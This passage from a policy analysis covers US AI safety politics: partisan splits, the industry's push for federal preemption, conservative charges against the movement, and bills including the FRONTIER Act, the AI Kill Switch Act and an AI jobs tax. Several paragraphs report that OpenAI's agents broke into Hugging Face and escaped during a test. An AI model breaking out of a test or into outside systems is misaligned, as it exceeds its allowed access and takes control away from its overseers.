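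To explain the split, the sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap emphasize a long campaign by conservative think tanks and industry to cast doubt on the science. If they are right, the AI industry could turn Republicans against safety rules however carefully the movement chose its allies. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula argued in *Party Cues in the News* (2021) that Republican voters were also reacting against Democratic politicians, whose views on climate often appeared in the news. By that reasoning, a campaign led by people from Mamdani's circle would run a real risk of provoking a similar reaction.

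AI regulation should be easier to pass than climate policy in one respect, because voters would notice its economic costs less. Cutting emissions threatened jobs in coal and oil states, many of them Republican, and raised fears about gasoline prices. Few voters would notice a change in their monthly bills from an audit of Anthropic, and many in both parties already blame data centers for raising electricity prices.

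The populist reply, which garrison makes, is that a partisan's backing doesn't hurt a popular policy. When Sanders came out against Flock's license plate cameras, many right-wing users shared his post with comments like "Bernie sucks, but this is based." Social media comments are weak evidence, and limits on carbon dioxide were popular in national polls too. But the reaction suggests that some conservatives can dislike a politician and still agree with him about a technology company.

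Utah provides better evidence. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, wrote a bill that would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. In February 2026 the White House told the state senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, and the bill died in that chamber. In June Fiefia challenged a sitting Republican senator in a primary and won by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Nobody has shown that AI decided the primary, but opposing the White House on it evidently didn't stop him from winning. His bill still failed, though, and a federal bill would face the same White House.

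The movement's more moderate wing could also make AI safety look like a Democratic cause. McHugh reports in *Leading AI safety advocate likely to run for president* that Brad Carson, the former Democratic congressman who co-founded Public First, is likely to run. His group has spent millions on Republican candidates, but a Democratic presidential campaign would give Republicans an easy reason to discount that support.

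### The industry's case for one national rule

Technology companies say they would rather follow one federal standard than 50 state ones. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), made this argument at a debate in Washington on 1 December. He said state online safety laws already conflict, because some require companies to check users' ages while others limit the personal information needed to do it. Different definitions of an AI product could add to the confusion. Schruers argued that the cost falls hardest on small firms, some of which might withdraw from difficult states (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

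The tech trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, so a company operating nationwide has a lot to keep track of. CCIA also estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster use of AI and that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions, so the total is closer to a guess.

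Much of this argument has little to do with extinction risk. Most of the 131 laws can't have concerned frontier models, which only a few companies build, and those companies can afford lawyers. The dispute over frontier rules is mainly about whether a federal law should be a ceiling, which would bar states from requiring more than Congress does, or a floor, which would override only weaker state laws.

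Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against big technology companies, complained that an early House draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Fiefia would let Congress handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he objected to freezing state laws for even three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI". The movement would also lose more from a federal ceiling now than before the midterms, which gave Democrats full control of six more state governments.

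Opponents of regulation also argue that if American labs have to wait and Chinese labs don't, the world will get the same dangerous systems from a hostile government. Randan Steinhauser told Shapira, in *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?*, that she often hears this from Republicans. It is a serious objection to an American pause without a treaty, but a weak one to audits or whistleblower protection, which would barely slow labs down. The administration has also weakened its own case by approving chip sales to China. According to Lau and colleagues, by May 2026 it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped.

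Free-market critics add that safety rules can make companies less careful and protect the biggest ones. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that a mandate could create "a sort of false baseline of safety", with companies meeting the legal minimum instead of competing to do better. That could happen, but a minimum would still improve the behavior of any company now below it. The leading bills in Congress cover only very large developers, so the fear that rules would crush start-ups doesn't fit them.

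### The charge that AI safety is a progressive front

Some conservatives see the push for AI safety as a plot. The Dossier calls AI safety "a political project" that would revive the content moderation of the coronavirus years, when Twitter removed posts contradicting official health advice. It warns that a Democratic government would decide which AI products were good enough for society and use that power against dissenters. Conservative student writers in The Stanford Review allege that effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do the most good, exploited the Hugging Face incident and Jacob Coxon's resignation to win support for a slowdown.

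Many of their facts are right. Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, who founded Guardrails Alliance, are progressive organizers, and Hunt-Hendrix comes from a Texas oil family. The Dossier reports that Guardrails and its nonprofit have raised $11.7 million, which is plausible given the group's early fundraising target. The Dossier also quotes a 2025 post in which Thomas regretted that "oligarchs" had dismantled trust and safety teams. Its earlier article on Humans First correctly identified the people who incorporated that group.

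The Stanford Review is less reliable. It describes Jaan Tallinn as the leader of the Future of Life Institute, but the institute's president is Max Tegmark. It also reports that The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he announced his resignation online. If so, Coxon had planned the publicity, as people who resign in protest often do, but that doesn't make the danger he described less real. OpenAI itself disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

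"Donor-funded" is a fair description of much of the movement. "Progressive front" fits Guardrails, which is open about its politics, but not a movement whose largest political network also paid for Republican campaigns. The claim about censorship is the weakest. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the main House bill on frontier models, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. That is far from regulating what people may post. A future law could go further, but critics would have to show that somebody had proposed one.

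### The Great American AI Act and its successor

The Great American AI Act never got beyond a discussion draft, released in June 2026. It would have required AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. In return, it would have placed a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

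In July, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte turned the part of their draft on frontier models into the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party. The bill keeps independent audits and incident reports, and would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute called it the strongest federal proposal to date, but didn't want state laws to lapse before their federal replacements were ready, according to Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had advertised against the draft, said the new version was better but still needed "critical changes" (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026).

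After the election, Trahan began rewriting the bill. On 19 November she published an outline of the new version, which would let states keep stricter laws. It would also require companies to disclose their use of AI to build better AI and let auditors examine it. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

The rewrite gives the populists much of what they wanted on preemption, and Obernolte, the bill's best-known Republican, may withdraw his support as a result. That wouldn't matter in the House, but the bill still needs four Republicans in the Senate, and his name would help reassure them. Even the stronger version doesn't include a pause or a limit on how powerful a model can be. It would be the "baseline regulation" that the essay calls for first, before the longer struggle.

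### The AI Kill Switch Act

Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would require companies to be able to slow down or shut off their most powerful systems, and it would let the secretary of homeland security order them to do so in an emergency. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day. Carson and Brendan Steinhauser both praised the bill, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), so it has support from the cross-party groups that the essay's approach might put off.

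The bill would let the government switch off a company's main product, which sounds like the substantial check the essay asks for. However, it covers only systems that companies offer to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, and one of the models involved had not been released. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) therefore asks whether the bill would cover the incident that inspired it. The bill also applies only if the company earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, so a new model might be exempt for its first year on sale.

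The bill would leave the decision to Trump's cabinet for the next two years. It is in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January. If it doesn't pass by then, he will be better placed to try again, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post.

### Casar's tax on AI companies

Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act comes closest to the essay's language. It would tax the biggest AI companies to pay for a Work Protection Administration, which would create jobs to offset layoffs. The public employees' union AFSCME supports it, along with Demand Progress Action and Groundwork Action. Common Dreams reports that Casar said it would stop "AI billionaires" from getting rich by putting people out of work.

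Casar introduced the bill in the summer with two other Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee. Public First, which is backed by AI safety donors, had helped Foushee hold off a progressive challenger in March, yet she is now sponsoring one of the left's bills. The bill has no Republican sponsor and almost no chance of passing the current Republican House.

The tax could have a better chance next year than its politics suggest. Democrats could pass it without Republican votes if they put it in a reconciliation bill, which they can't do with the FRONTIER Act or the Kill Switch Act. Trump could still veto it, and Republicans would have little reason to help override him on a tax increase. The tax would meet the essay's demand that companies pay for the jobs they replace, but the labs could keep training more powerful models as long as they paid it.
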